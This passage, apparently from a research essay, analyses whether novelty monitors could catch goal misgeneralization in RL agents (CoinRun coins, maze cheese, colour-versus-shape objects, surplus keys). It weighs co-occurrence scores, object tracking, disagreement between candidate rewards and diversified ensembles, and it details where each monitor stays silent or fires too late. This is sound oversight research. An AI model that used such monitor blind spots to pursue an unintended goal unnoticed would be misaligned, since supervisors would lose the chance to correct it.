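where $p(i,j)$ is the share of images that contain both. The score is 1 for objects that only appear together, 0 for unrelated objects and −1 for objects that never appear together.

All the models tested on these photographs did 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points worse when an object appeared with things it isn't usually seen with. More training images didn't help. The gap was 9.5 points for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about five times as many images. Larger models reduced the gap but didn't close it.

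The results were more mixed in artificial scenes that combined objects which never appeared together in a training photograph. Two object detectors lost less accuracy there than on real photographs with unusual combinations of objects, but the classifier DINOv3 lost far more. When people listed what they saw, they found the main object 98.3% of the time when it was alone and 97.3% of the time in these scenes. DINOv3, fine-tuned on ordinary photographs, fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Training on photographs with extra objects pasted in raised its accuracy in these scenes to 96.0%.

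A pretrained network hasn't learned that CoinRun's coins appear beside walls, so that association shouldn't make it miss a coin elsewhere. Fine-tuning on ordinary CoinRun frames could teach it the association. A designer could avoid this by pasting coins in random places when training the network to recognise objects, then using unaltered frames to learn which objects normally appear together. Nobody has tested this two-step approach on CoinRun.

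NPMI could also serve as a novelty signal, though Gairola and colleagues measured only recognition. In the earlier frame-count example, the coin and the wall would have an NPMI of 1. A coin next to an obstacle that never appeared near the end of a level would score −1. A coin on bare ground would be harder to flag, because the novelty is the missing wall and NPMI only scores objects that are present. NPMI also ignores the distance between objects, as does the joint detector in the frame-count example.

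Models that combine vision and language don't reliably avoid these errors. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 of them and two object detectors on photographs where an object was unexpectedly present or absent. The models often missed obvious objects or reported objects that weren't there. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that the surrounding scene helps such models name an object that fits but distracts them from one that doesn't. In CoinRun, a model that reported a missing coin as present beside the wall would prevent even the late alarm.

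Many anomaly detectors are also poorly suited to CoinRun, where a familiar object appears in a new place. *VisTa* (2025) uses CLIP to find unfamiliar objects and has to restore the context lost when it crops each object out of the image. Without that context, a coin looks the same wherever it is placed. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) tries to fix what it describes as a gap in existing CLIP-based detectors, which look for local defects but don't check whether a normal object fits its surroundings.

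*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) provides data for training models to spot out-of-place objects. The dataset has 97,722 images made by replacing objects in photographs, and a vision-language model labeled each new object as fitting the scene or not. But these labels reflect what is normal in the world at large. Many platform games have coins in the middle of their levels, so a model with general knowledge might not flag CoinRun's misplaced coin as unusual. A detector has to learn from the training levels where the coin normally appears.

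### Naming the objects

The most direct solution is to tell the monitor which objects to track. Zhang and colleagues did this for a game-playing agent called OC-STORM. A person marks the important objects, usually in 6 to 12 frames, and a pretrained network then finds them in new frames and gives each its own set of features. If the coin and the wall were marked, a monitor could learn the usual distance between them and flag a coin without a wall as soon as it appeared. A new background colour would have no direct effect on its novelty score.

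An object-based representation depends on finding the objects reliably. In 13 of 26 Atari games, the software could consistently identify everything that mattered, and tracking objects raised the average score from 148% to 186% of human level. In the other 13, where it could not, the score rose only from 81% to 83%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that features from SAM2, one of the two networks they tried, may lose information about an object's position, which is what changes in CoinRun. A monitor could record the coordinates separately.

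Someone also has to choose which objects to monitor. A designer who suspected a problem with the coin could move it during training. Without that suspicion, the designer could list every type of object in the game, but ten types would give the monitor 45 pairs to check. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per frame, about 36% of ordinary frames would trigger at least one. The monitor also couldn't tell the coin from the lamp in the earlier example.

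## Would disagreement between candidate rewards have raised the alarm?

A monitor could keep several candidate rewards, instead of tracking pairs of objects, and raise an alarm when the candidates disagree about the present situation. It would not report a change that makes no difference to any candidate.

Nobody has measured how often disagreement between candidate rewards would raise an alarm in CoinRun. In the closest experiment, from 2023, Armstrong and colleagues used two candidate rewards to retrain the agent, but they didn't test disagreement between them as an alarm. The claims about alarms below are therefore inferred from how the methods work.

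### Splitting ten points between the coin and the wall

Suppose a reward model gives a frame $w_c$ points if it shows the coin and $w_w$ points if it shows the wall. Every training frame with one also showed the other and paid 10, so training fixes only the sum:

$$w_c+w_w=10.$$

If both weights are non-negative whole numbers, eleven splits fit the data, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0. We assume they are equally likely. The monitor predicts each frame's reward under all eleven and uses the standard deviation of the predictions as its signal.

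| Frame shows | Predicted rewards | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin only | 0 to 10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Wall only | 0 to 10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin and wall, new background | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The same, if the background may matter | 5 to 15 | 10 | 3.2 |

The signal rises for both new combinations and stays at zero for the familiar ones. It also stays at zero for the new background colour, but only because the model has no weight for it. The last row adds that weight, which can be any whole number from −5 to 5. The colour never appeared in training, so the data can't rule out any of these values, and the signal gives a false alarm again.

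The lamp causes the same problem if it always hung beside the wall and the model includes a weight for it. In that case, 66 splits of the ten points fit the data, and across them the reward for a coin alone and the reward for a lamp alone each have a standard deviation of 2.7. The monitor can ignore the lamp only if its designer knew to leave it out of the model.

But candidate rewards make it easy to use a supervisor's answer. If the supervisor confirms that a coin on its own is worth 10, the wall and the lamp must both be worth 0, and neither will trigger the alarm again.

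### Agreement until the end wall

The example rewards the agent for seeing the coin, whereas CoinRun rewards it for touching the coin, and this affects the lead time. In the 200-frame level used earlier, a candidate that rewards touching the coin and one that rewards reaching the wall both predict a reward of 0 when the coin comes into view at frame 80. Both still predict 0 when the agent passes under the coin at frame 100, because it has touched neither the coin nor the wall. Their predictions first differ at the wall, 100 steps after the agent missed the coin, which is too late.

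To raise the alarm sooner, the monitor has to compare the candidates' predictions for the route ahead. At frame 80, the agent's route is worth about 8.9 after discounting under the wall candidate and 0 under the coin candidate, which assigns 9.8 to climbing to the coin. An alarm based on the 9.8 lost by not climbing could fire as soon as the coin appeared, with a lead time of 20 steps. It would correctly not fire if the coin blocked the only way to the right.

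This comparison is hard to compute because both candidate rewards have the same values on ordinary levels, so critics trained there, one per candidate, would learn from identical numbers. The monitor would need either a model of the game in which to try out routes or training on levels with the coin moved.

The disagreement also doesn't show that the agent has the wrong goal. An agent that correctly climbed to the coin would be taking a route that earns no reward under the wall candidate, so a monitor that checked every candidate would raise an alarm for that agent too.

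### The written reward as evidence

Candidate rewards can also come from the designer's own reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in the context of the training environments the designer had in mind. Two reward functions that produce similar behaviour in those environments should then be about equally likely to be what the designer wants, even though the designer wrote only one of them.

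A reward in this method is a set of weights $w$ on features of the environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote and $\tilde M$ the training environment. An agent that pursues $\tilde w$ there collects certain average feature totals, $\tilde\phi$. The probability that $w$ is what the designer really wants is

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

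Here $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before anyone sees the written reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ corrects for candidates that would give every behaviour a high score. If the agent always reaches the coin and the wall together in training, their totals in $\tilde\phi$ are equal, and $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$ depends only on the sum of their weights. If all eleven splits started out equally likely, the formula then leaves them equally likely.

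Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. Because $\tilde\phi$ contains no lava, training gives no information about its weight, and some of the likely candidates penalise it heavily. The robot sampled candidates and chose the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally.

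Lava is a new object, so a list of terrain types from training would also have revealed it. A second test is closer to CoinRun. Two sensors always agreed on the terrain type in training, but on the test map one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Both readings were familiar, and only their combination was new. The cautious robot entered the lava cells less often than the literal one and preferred a target on which both sensors agreed.

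The uncertainty also differs between the two cases. Only the prior limits the weight of lava. Training fixes the total for the coin and the wall at 10, so if neither weight can be negative, a coin on its own is worth between 0 and 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then removed the ready-made terrain features and gave the robot 50 numbers per cell. When the designer's reward was a linear function of these numbers, the robot still avoided most of the lava. When the reward depended on a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target. In CoinRun, candidate rewards built on features that omit the coin likewise could not differ in how they value it.

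### What a cautious agent would do with the coin

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The misplaced coin is also a good surprise. In Lavaland, the robot could head for a target that both sensors recognised, but a CoinRun level with a moved coin has no equivalent target because the coin is no longer beside the wall.

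What the agent does next depends on how it plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared scoring each whole route by the candidate reward that rates it lowest with choosing the lowest-rating candidate separately at every step. The step-by-step version proved more robust in Lavaland. With one coin candidate and one wall candidate, it scores every CoinRun route at 0, because at each step at least one candidate gives no reward. Unless the designer adjusts the zero point of the rewards, the agent then has no reason to go anywhere.

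The whole-route version favours a route that satisfies both candidates. Touching the coin ends a CoinRun level, so the cautious agent would first have to run past the coin to the wall, exactly as the failed agent does, and then come back. If the terrain allowed a return, this route would be worth 8.2 under the wall candidate and 7.4 under the coin candidate in the 200-frame level.

Averaging the candidate rewards is simpler, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it amounts to planning with a single average reward, which ignores the uncertainty. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a policy whose choices reflect each candidate's weight. In CoinRun, such a policy might go for the coin about half the time if two candidates had equal weight. This spreads the risk across levels but gives a supervisor no signal for when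 to step in.

The obvious alternative is to ask the designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot looks for features that its user's demonstrations didn't clearly optimise, asks about them by name (for example, how to handle "distance to the laptop"), and requests more demonstrations. This might not work for CoinRun's training levels, because every demonstration would bring the character close to both the coin and the wall. Both distances would probably look well optimised, so the robot might not ask about either.

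### Why several networks may agree on the wrong goal

A person wrote the features in these examples. With images, researchers usually get several candidates by training neural networks from different random starting points, and then measure how much the networks disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models for a language model, trained on the same data, gave substantially different scores to the same answers. The scores didn't just differ by a constant, which wouldn't have changed which answer was best.

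But this kind of disagreement may not be about the coin, because the networks share an inductive bias and may all rely on the wall. Suppose 99 out of 100 networks would rely on the wall alone and one would rely on the coin alone. A monitor with five networks would then have a 95% chance of containing no coin network, in which case its networks would not disagree about a misplaced coin.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses disagreement among value networks to make an agent more cautious. The method assumes that uncertainty puts an upper bound on the error in the reward. Five networks that all relied on the wall would violate that assumption, because they would agree exactly while their prediction for a coin on its own was off by 10 points.

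Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) found direct evidence of this problem in image classification. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, they changed the Waterbirds dataset so that every training bird appeared on its matching background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks was 34.8% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither had learned to rely mainly on the bird. Their method, DivDis, scored 82.4% on the same measure.

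### Training predictors to disagree

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads. All the heads must give the correct labels on the training data. On a second set of unlabelled images, where the two features come apart, training makes the heads' predictions as close to statistically independent as possible. It does this by minimising their mutual information,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big],$$

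where $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the predictions of two heads. The result is zero when knowing one prediction reveals nothing about the other.

The test frames counted earlier show how this could separate the coin from the wall. Two heads that both responded to the wall would have a mutual information of 0.47 bits. If one responded to the coin and the other to the wall, their mutual information would be 0, because the coin and the wall are independent in these frames. Both pairs of heads would fit the training frames perfectly.

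A person then has to choose a head. Lee and colleagues ask for labels on the images where the heads disagree most, and on one artificial task a single label was enough. The same disagreement score could serve as a novelty signal, although they used it only to choose which images to label.

The heads, however, learn to disagree from examples of the change that the alarm is supposed to detect. In CoinRun, someone would first have to collect frames in which the coin and the wall are apart, so the method couldn't protect the agent in the first such level. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train diverse ensembles without a separate set of unfamiliar images. But no CoinRun training frame separates the coin from the wall, so it isn't clear that such an ensemble would learn to disagree about the coin.

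*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) comes closest to turning disagreement into an alarm. It trains classifiers to keep their predictions on ordinary data but disagree on samples that may have shifted, then uses them in a statistical test for harmful change. The test needs multiple new samples, so in CoinRun it would probably take several levels to produce a result.

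Even with suitable frames, the heads may disagree about the wrong thing. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues independently tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains predictors to disagree on as many unlabelled images as possible. In their main tests, DivDis did best when the true and misleading features were unrelated in the unlabelled images, and D-BAT did best when the two always conflicted. Outside these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

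Using the second-best network also lowered scores by up to 20 points, and adding more predictors didn't make up for it. On the modified Waterbirds data, D-BAT scored 57.1% with both two and five predictors. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a set of predictors can disagree on at least half of the unlabelled examples without any of them doing better than chance. An alarm could therefore have one head that relies on the wall and another that relies on the shape of the ground, for instance, and a misplaced coin would cause no disagreement between them.

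### The CoinRun test of 2023

Armstrong and colleagues applied this idea to CoinRun with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had used diversification in reinforcement learning before.

They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. For the ACE agent, they then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saved the first 50 steps of each. Each example included the last two images, to capture the character's momentum, and a grey bar that encoded its action. These new examples came with no rewards. ACE compared them with rewarded and unrewarded examples from the original levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

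Armstrong and colleagues used the candidate rewards in two ways. One agent, which they call "prudent", maximised the average of the two. For the other, a person compared a high-scoring image from each candidate and chose the one that showed the right goal, which provided a single bit of information. This second agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. They tested the agents on 50,000 other levels with moved coins.

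| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves (baseline) | 55.50% | n/a |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

With 50,000 levels, the standard error of each percentage is only about 0.2 points, so random sampling of levels can't explain the differences. Variation between training runs might explain part of them, since the paper gives one score per agent and doesn't report that variation.

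Unlike the standard agent, the agent retrained with the chosen candidate had also practised on the test distribution. The paper doesn't report a fair control, which would have given the standard agent the same 100,000 steps with the wall candidate as its reward. But the extra practice was only 0.05% of the original 200 million steps, and the agent's behaviour also suggests a real change of goal. In one level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the retrained agent went back for the coin.

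The retrained agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. It closed 36% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Without a result for an agent trained directly on moved coins, we can't tell how many of the remaining misses came from the wrong goal and how many from difficult terrain.

The averaging agent may have scored lower because it tried to run to the wall and then back to the coin. If touching the coin ended the level, as in the original game, that route would earn the most under the average of the two candidate rewards, but the agent would fail whenever it couldn't get back to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues say this agent tries to achieve both goals, but they don't report the routes it took.

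### The alarm nobody measured

The test shows that frames without rewards can help distinguish the coin from the wall as possible goals. It doesn't show that the two candidates would have disagreed in time to raise the alarm. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed on ordinary levels or on levels with moved coins. It also gives no lead times or ask-for-help percentage.

The candidates also could not have served as a warning during the first 50 levels, because ACE used those levels to create them. A standard agent that missed the coin at the reported rate would have missed it about 20 times in 50 levels. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023), Armstrong said he saw good progress with half as many examples and that the company aimed to need none. Kahn writes that ACE itself tests which goal best explains the new data, but in the paper,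 the new data contained no rewards that could settle the question, and a person chose the goal.

Aligned AI, which developed ACE, also ran the test, and the 2023 paper calls the algorithm proprietary without describing how it works. Kahn reported that a patent was pending and that the company had recently raised $730,000. No independent group appears to have repeated the CoinRun result.

A largely overlapping team has since published the method (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* describes a version for classifiers that sort images or text into two classes. Two heads first learn the training labels. ACE then finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those, without forcing them to disagree on the others. This suits CoinRun better than D-BAT's approach,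 because a coin head and a wall head should agree about most frames, which show neither object.

The designer still has to estimate the mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples on which the two concepts differ. Daniels and colleagues varied this share from 10% to 100% on six datasets. With its assumed minimum set to 10%, ACE did best among the methods at a share of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the share rose. With the minimum set to 50%, it did best at shares of 50% and above and poorly below that.

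In CoinRun, the true share of examples on which the candidate rewards differ could be very small, since the reward comes in a single step. The 2023 exploration produced at most 2,500 examples. If the coin and wall candidates differed on 50 of them, requiring the heads to disagree on at least 10% would force 250 disagreements, and at least 200 of those would be about something other than the coin and the wall. An alarm built on these heads could then go off in ordinary situations. A minimum of 1% would avoid this, but the heads would have only 25 examples to learn the difference from.

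## Do the maze and key-collecting cases give the same verdict?

The CoinRun verdict doesn't apply unchanged to the three other cases that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. In the first, a mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper-right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the second, a mouse trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. In the third, an agent that earned its reward by opening chests kept collecting keys it didn't need.

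Neither Langosco and colleagues nor the follow-up studies below ran a novelty detector on these cases, so every verdict in the table is an inference from how each signal works.

| Signal | Misplaced cheese | Yellow gem and red line | More keys than chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the next action | Late, at the empty corner | Unclear, may vary between agents | Late, if at all |
| Novelty of the whole image | Early but faint | Early if the objects are visible | Late or silent |
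| Positions or counts of named objects | Early | Early | Early, if it compares the two counts |
| Agent's latent representation | Unknown, but early in a related network | May depend on the agent's random seed | Unknown |
| Error in predicting the next frame or reward | Late, when the level doesn't end | Late, when the agent touches an object | Silent |
| Disagreement between candidate rewards about the route ahead | Early | Early | Silent |

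### Cheese in the wrong part of the maze

A program generates random mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, with exactly one direct route between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the upper-right corner throughout training, then placed it at random. The mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese. As in CoinRun, the change separated the feature that causes the reward, here the cheese, from its correlate, the corner.

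The maze and CoinRun cases differ in what the agent can see. In the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyse a network from the same series of experiments and note that it sees the whole maze at once. The misplaced cheese is therefore in view before the mouse takes a step. In CoinRun, nothing could reveal the moved coin until it scrolled into view.

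The mouse goes wrong where the route to the corner splits from the route to the cheese. If this fork is 30 steps from the start, an alarm on the first frame has a lead time of 30 steps. If the routes split at the starting square, the lead time is zero, but a supervisor can still step in before the first move.

Seeing the whole maze at once also reduces false alarms. Only the mouse moves, so a detector for misplaced cheese needs to check just one frame per maze. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary frames would then flag about 1% of ordinary mazes, whereas in the CoinRun example it flagged up to 87% of ordinary levels. If one maze in 100 had misplaced cheese and the detector caught every one, about half its alarms would be real.

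A whole-image detector would still work poorly, because each maze square covers only about 7 of the 4,096 pixels the agent receives (less than 0.2%) and the walls are different in every maze. A detector that tracks the cheese's position would do better, but it would need the position relative to the maze's upper-right corner. If the padding is even on all sides, that corner is near the middle of the image in a 5-by-5 maze. Cheese near the middle would then be familiar from small mazes, so a detector that recorded only its place in the image would not flag it in a large one.

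The other signals are no faster than in CoinRun. The misplaced cheese doesn't move, so a model that predicts the next frame makes no error about it. The model's first clear error comes at the corner, where the level doesn't end. The policy's uncertainty about its next action would probably peak there too, as it did at CoinRun's end wall. An alarm at the corner has a lead time of −30 steps in the example, but a supervisor could still send the mouse back to the cheese.

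### A network that tracks its cheese

In a paper with the same title as the blog post, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the cheese inside a trained network. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, each with a different-sized upper-right region where the cheese could appear. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

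They examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly preserves the layout of the image. They found by eye 11 channels whose values tracked the cheese's position. In channel 55, for example, the positive numbers appeared where the cheese was and moved with it.

One test of whether the network used these channels replaced their values with values from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the mouse's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. So the channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though they carry some other information. Setting a single number in channel 55 to a high value often drew the mouse towards the matching part of the maze.

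A commenter on the blog post asked why Turner and colleagues treated channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only record where the cheese is. The distinction doesn't matter for novelty detection, because either way a monitor could read the cheese's approximate position from the channel and compare it with the positions that occurred in training.

The mouse's choices are a poorer guide to where the cheese is than the network's middle-layer channels. In mazes with a fork and with cheese outside the 5-by-5 region, this network still reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. According to Turner and colleagues, the distance between the cheese and the corner most strongly influenced the mouse's choice. In one maze, the mouse detoured four squares for cheese near the corner, while in another it passed up cheese only two squares off its route but further from the corner. The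 cheese affects the mouse's decisions least when it is far from its training position, which is when an alarm is most needed, but the middle-layer channels still track it there.

A later layer of the same network looks less useful. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a blog post from July 2023, examined the last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to directions. When the cheese was in its training region, a total activation above 30 in channel 121 meant that the route to the cheese almost certainly led up. At forks where the total was above 30 but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of mazes and usually missed the cheese. These forks were further from the cheese on average than those in the first group, which exaggerates the contrast.

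Switching off channel 121 in mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%, so the channel was causing some of the wrong turns. A detector that read only this channel would get a familiar "go up" value whether the route led to the cheese or to an empty corner. A detector that read the whole layer might find an unusual combination of values.

Latent-based detection is therefore more promising in this network than in the CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues studied, provided the detector reads the middle layer. They tested only the layer just before the action outputs and found no usable sign of the coin there.

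But this network's training had already partly separated the cheese from the corner. The mouse had to find the cheese within a region of 25 squares, so tracking it helped. Tracking wouldn't help a network trained with the cheese always in the corner. Mini and colleagues excluded the networks trained on regions of 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 squares from part of their analysis because neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. A network can represent an object that it doesn't pursue, but they report no cheese-tracking channels for the fixed-corner network. Moving the cheese around a single maze would show whether any of that network's channels follow it.

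### A yellow gem or a red line

The second case removes position as a cue. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. Excluding mazes where the mouse had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

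The test separates yellow from the line shape, which always occurred together in training. The causal feature is harder to identify here than in CoinRun, where the game's code rewards the agent for reaching the coin. Training rewarded reaching an object that was both yellow and a line, so Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines.

Image novelty should fire on the first frame because both objects are new and the agent can see the whole maze. But the red line is as unfamiliar as the yellow object that isn't a line, so the score would be just as high if the mouse went to the red line. An early alarm would give a supervisor time to choose the right object but wouldn't show which one it was. Candidate rewards for "yellow" and "line" would also differ from the start, so the supervisor would at least know to ask the designer which feature was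 intended.

The objects also have to be visible. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that they can disappear when the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to the 64 by 64 that the agent receives. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When they were visible, they covered one to four pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore consider the preference for the gem a relatively weak result.

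A rough calculation suggests that the mouse nonetheless preferred the gem to the line. If the two objects disappear independently, the mouse sees only the gem in 40% of mazes, only the line in 10%, both in 40% and neither in 10%. If it went to the object it could see when there was only one, and picked at random when it saw both or neither, it would reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes. If it instead always chose the gem when it saw both, it would do so in about 85%, close to the measured 89%.

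A detector that uses the agent's image would pick up nothing new in one maze in ten, which would look like an ordinary training maze with the line missing. A monitor can avoid this by using the full-size image, where each maze square is about 20 pixels wide.

### Why another random seed can change the choice

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also built a simpler version of the game to investigate the cause of the apparent preference for colour. It had 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and objects large enough to see. They trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels.

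Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, although several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, while others still chose the gem. Most agents reached an object as efficiently as before.

Their explanation is based on how a computer stores colour. An image is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. So an agent can learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both.

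| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | bright | bright | dark |
| Red line | bright | dark | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright | dark |

An agent that relies on the red grid barely detects a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid detects both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these are the agents that choose the green line. In a further test on black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over a red line. The choice of grid therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

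There were also rare exceptions. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one both was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

An image-based signal gives all 100 agents the same score on the same maze, even though some go to the line and others to the gem. A signal from the latent representation could differ between agents, but if an agent relies on the red grid, its latent representation may barely encode a green line. Results from testing a latent-based detector on one agent might not hold for another trained by the same procedure.

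The agent's uncertainty about its next action is equally hard to predict from the reported preferences. An agent that chooses each object half the time may be uncertain at every fork, or it may go confidently to whichever object is closer.

### Shape guides the choice in a later experiment

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape generally guiding agents' choices more than colour did. They trained agents to find objects with one of three colours and one of four shapes. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained on a single object and 96 trained on one object and then a second. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

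| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size | 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 | 5 by 5 | 8 by 8 |
| Agent's image | 64 by 64 pixels | 64 by 64 pixels | 128 by 128 pixels |
| Width of a maze square | 2 to 3 pixels | about 13 pixels | about 16 pixels |
| Training goal | Yellow line | Mainly yellow or white lines | Red, blue or black object, in four shapes |
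| Agents per training recipe | Several | 100 or more | 1 |
| What guided the choice | Colour | Mostly the colour grid, varying with the seed | Mostly shape |

Object size probably explains part of the difference, since one to four pixels leave little room for a shape. It can't explain all of it, because the colour grid still mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's larger images. The choice of colours may also matter. If Brown and Young's corridors are light, red, blue and black objects all appear as dark shapes in the green grid, so an agent relying on that grid could tell them apart only by shape. Brown and Young cite earlier evidence that convolutional networks favour shape, but network type can't be the whole explanation, because the other two experiments also used convolutional networks.

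These results don't support a general rule that agents follow colour or that they follow shape. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so the average over their 108 agents is more reliable than any single agent's preference. Someone designing a monitor would have to measure the preferences of the agent in use.

An agent's preferences can also depend on the order of its training. Brown and Young trained agents in two stages, and a preference learned for the first object often persisted after training on the second. Reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents trained on the same objects could therefore choose differently in the same maze, even though an image-based signal would give both the same score.

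Brown and Young's agents were also consistent. The researchers gave each object one score per agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which of the two objects the agent would reach more often. An observer watching for erratic behaviour around unfamiliar objects would probably see little of it.

### More keys than chests

In the third case, an agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches, and when it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The test levels contained no new objects and no familiar object in a new place.

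The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in the inventory, a display in the top-right corner of the screen that shows the keys it already has. It could spend the rest of the episode there with a chest unopened.

Keys are more than a spurious correlate of reward, because the agent needs one to open each chest. With $K$ keys and $C$ chests, it can open at most $\min(K,C)$ chests. In training, keys were scarce, so each extra key let the agent open one more chest. The rules were the same in the test, but chests were scarce, so once the agent held enough keys for the remaining chests, more keys didn't help.

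A detector that registers only which objects are present would miss the change, since every level has both keys and chests. Counting each type separately may not be enough either. Suppose training levels have one to five keys and twice as many chests, so four keys appear with eight chests, and two chests with one key. A test level with four keys and two chests then contains no unfamiliar count, and the detector can flag it only by comparing the two counts.

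The ratio is an awkward measure because it changes as the agent plays. The difference is more stable. Let $K_t$ be the number of keys at step $t$, including those in the agent's hand, and $C_t$ the number of closed chests:

$$D_t=K_t-C_t.$$

Picking up a key changes neither number, and opening a chest lowers both by one, so $D_t$ stays the same throughout a level. It is −3 in a level with three keys and six chests, and +3 in one with six keys and three chests. In training it was never positive. If the whole maze is in view, a detector based on $D_t$ could fire on the first frame, long before the agent sets off for a key it can't use. The detector would also have to count the keys in the inventory display, or its key count would fall whenever the agent picked one up.

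Whole-image novelty would rise later, if at all. It might rise when the inventory showed more keys than the agent had ever held in training, but by then the agent could already have collected some it didn't need. The agent's uncertainty about its next action might rise when it got stuck beneath the inventory display. The error of a model that predicts the next frame wouldn't rise, because keys and chests work as they did in training.

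Disagreement between candidate reward functions would also fail as a signal, for a reason that doesn't apply to CoinRun. The agent received reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys, so every candidate that fits the training data would reward only chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because keys give more frequent feedback than chests, so it could learn the wrong goal even though the data identified the right reward.

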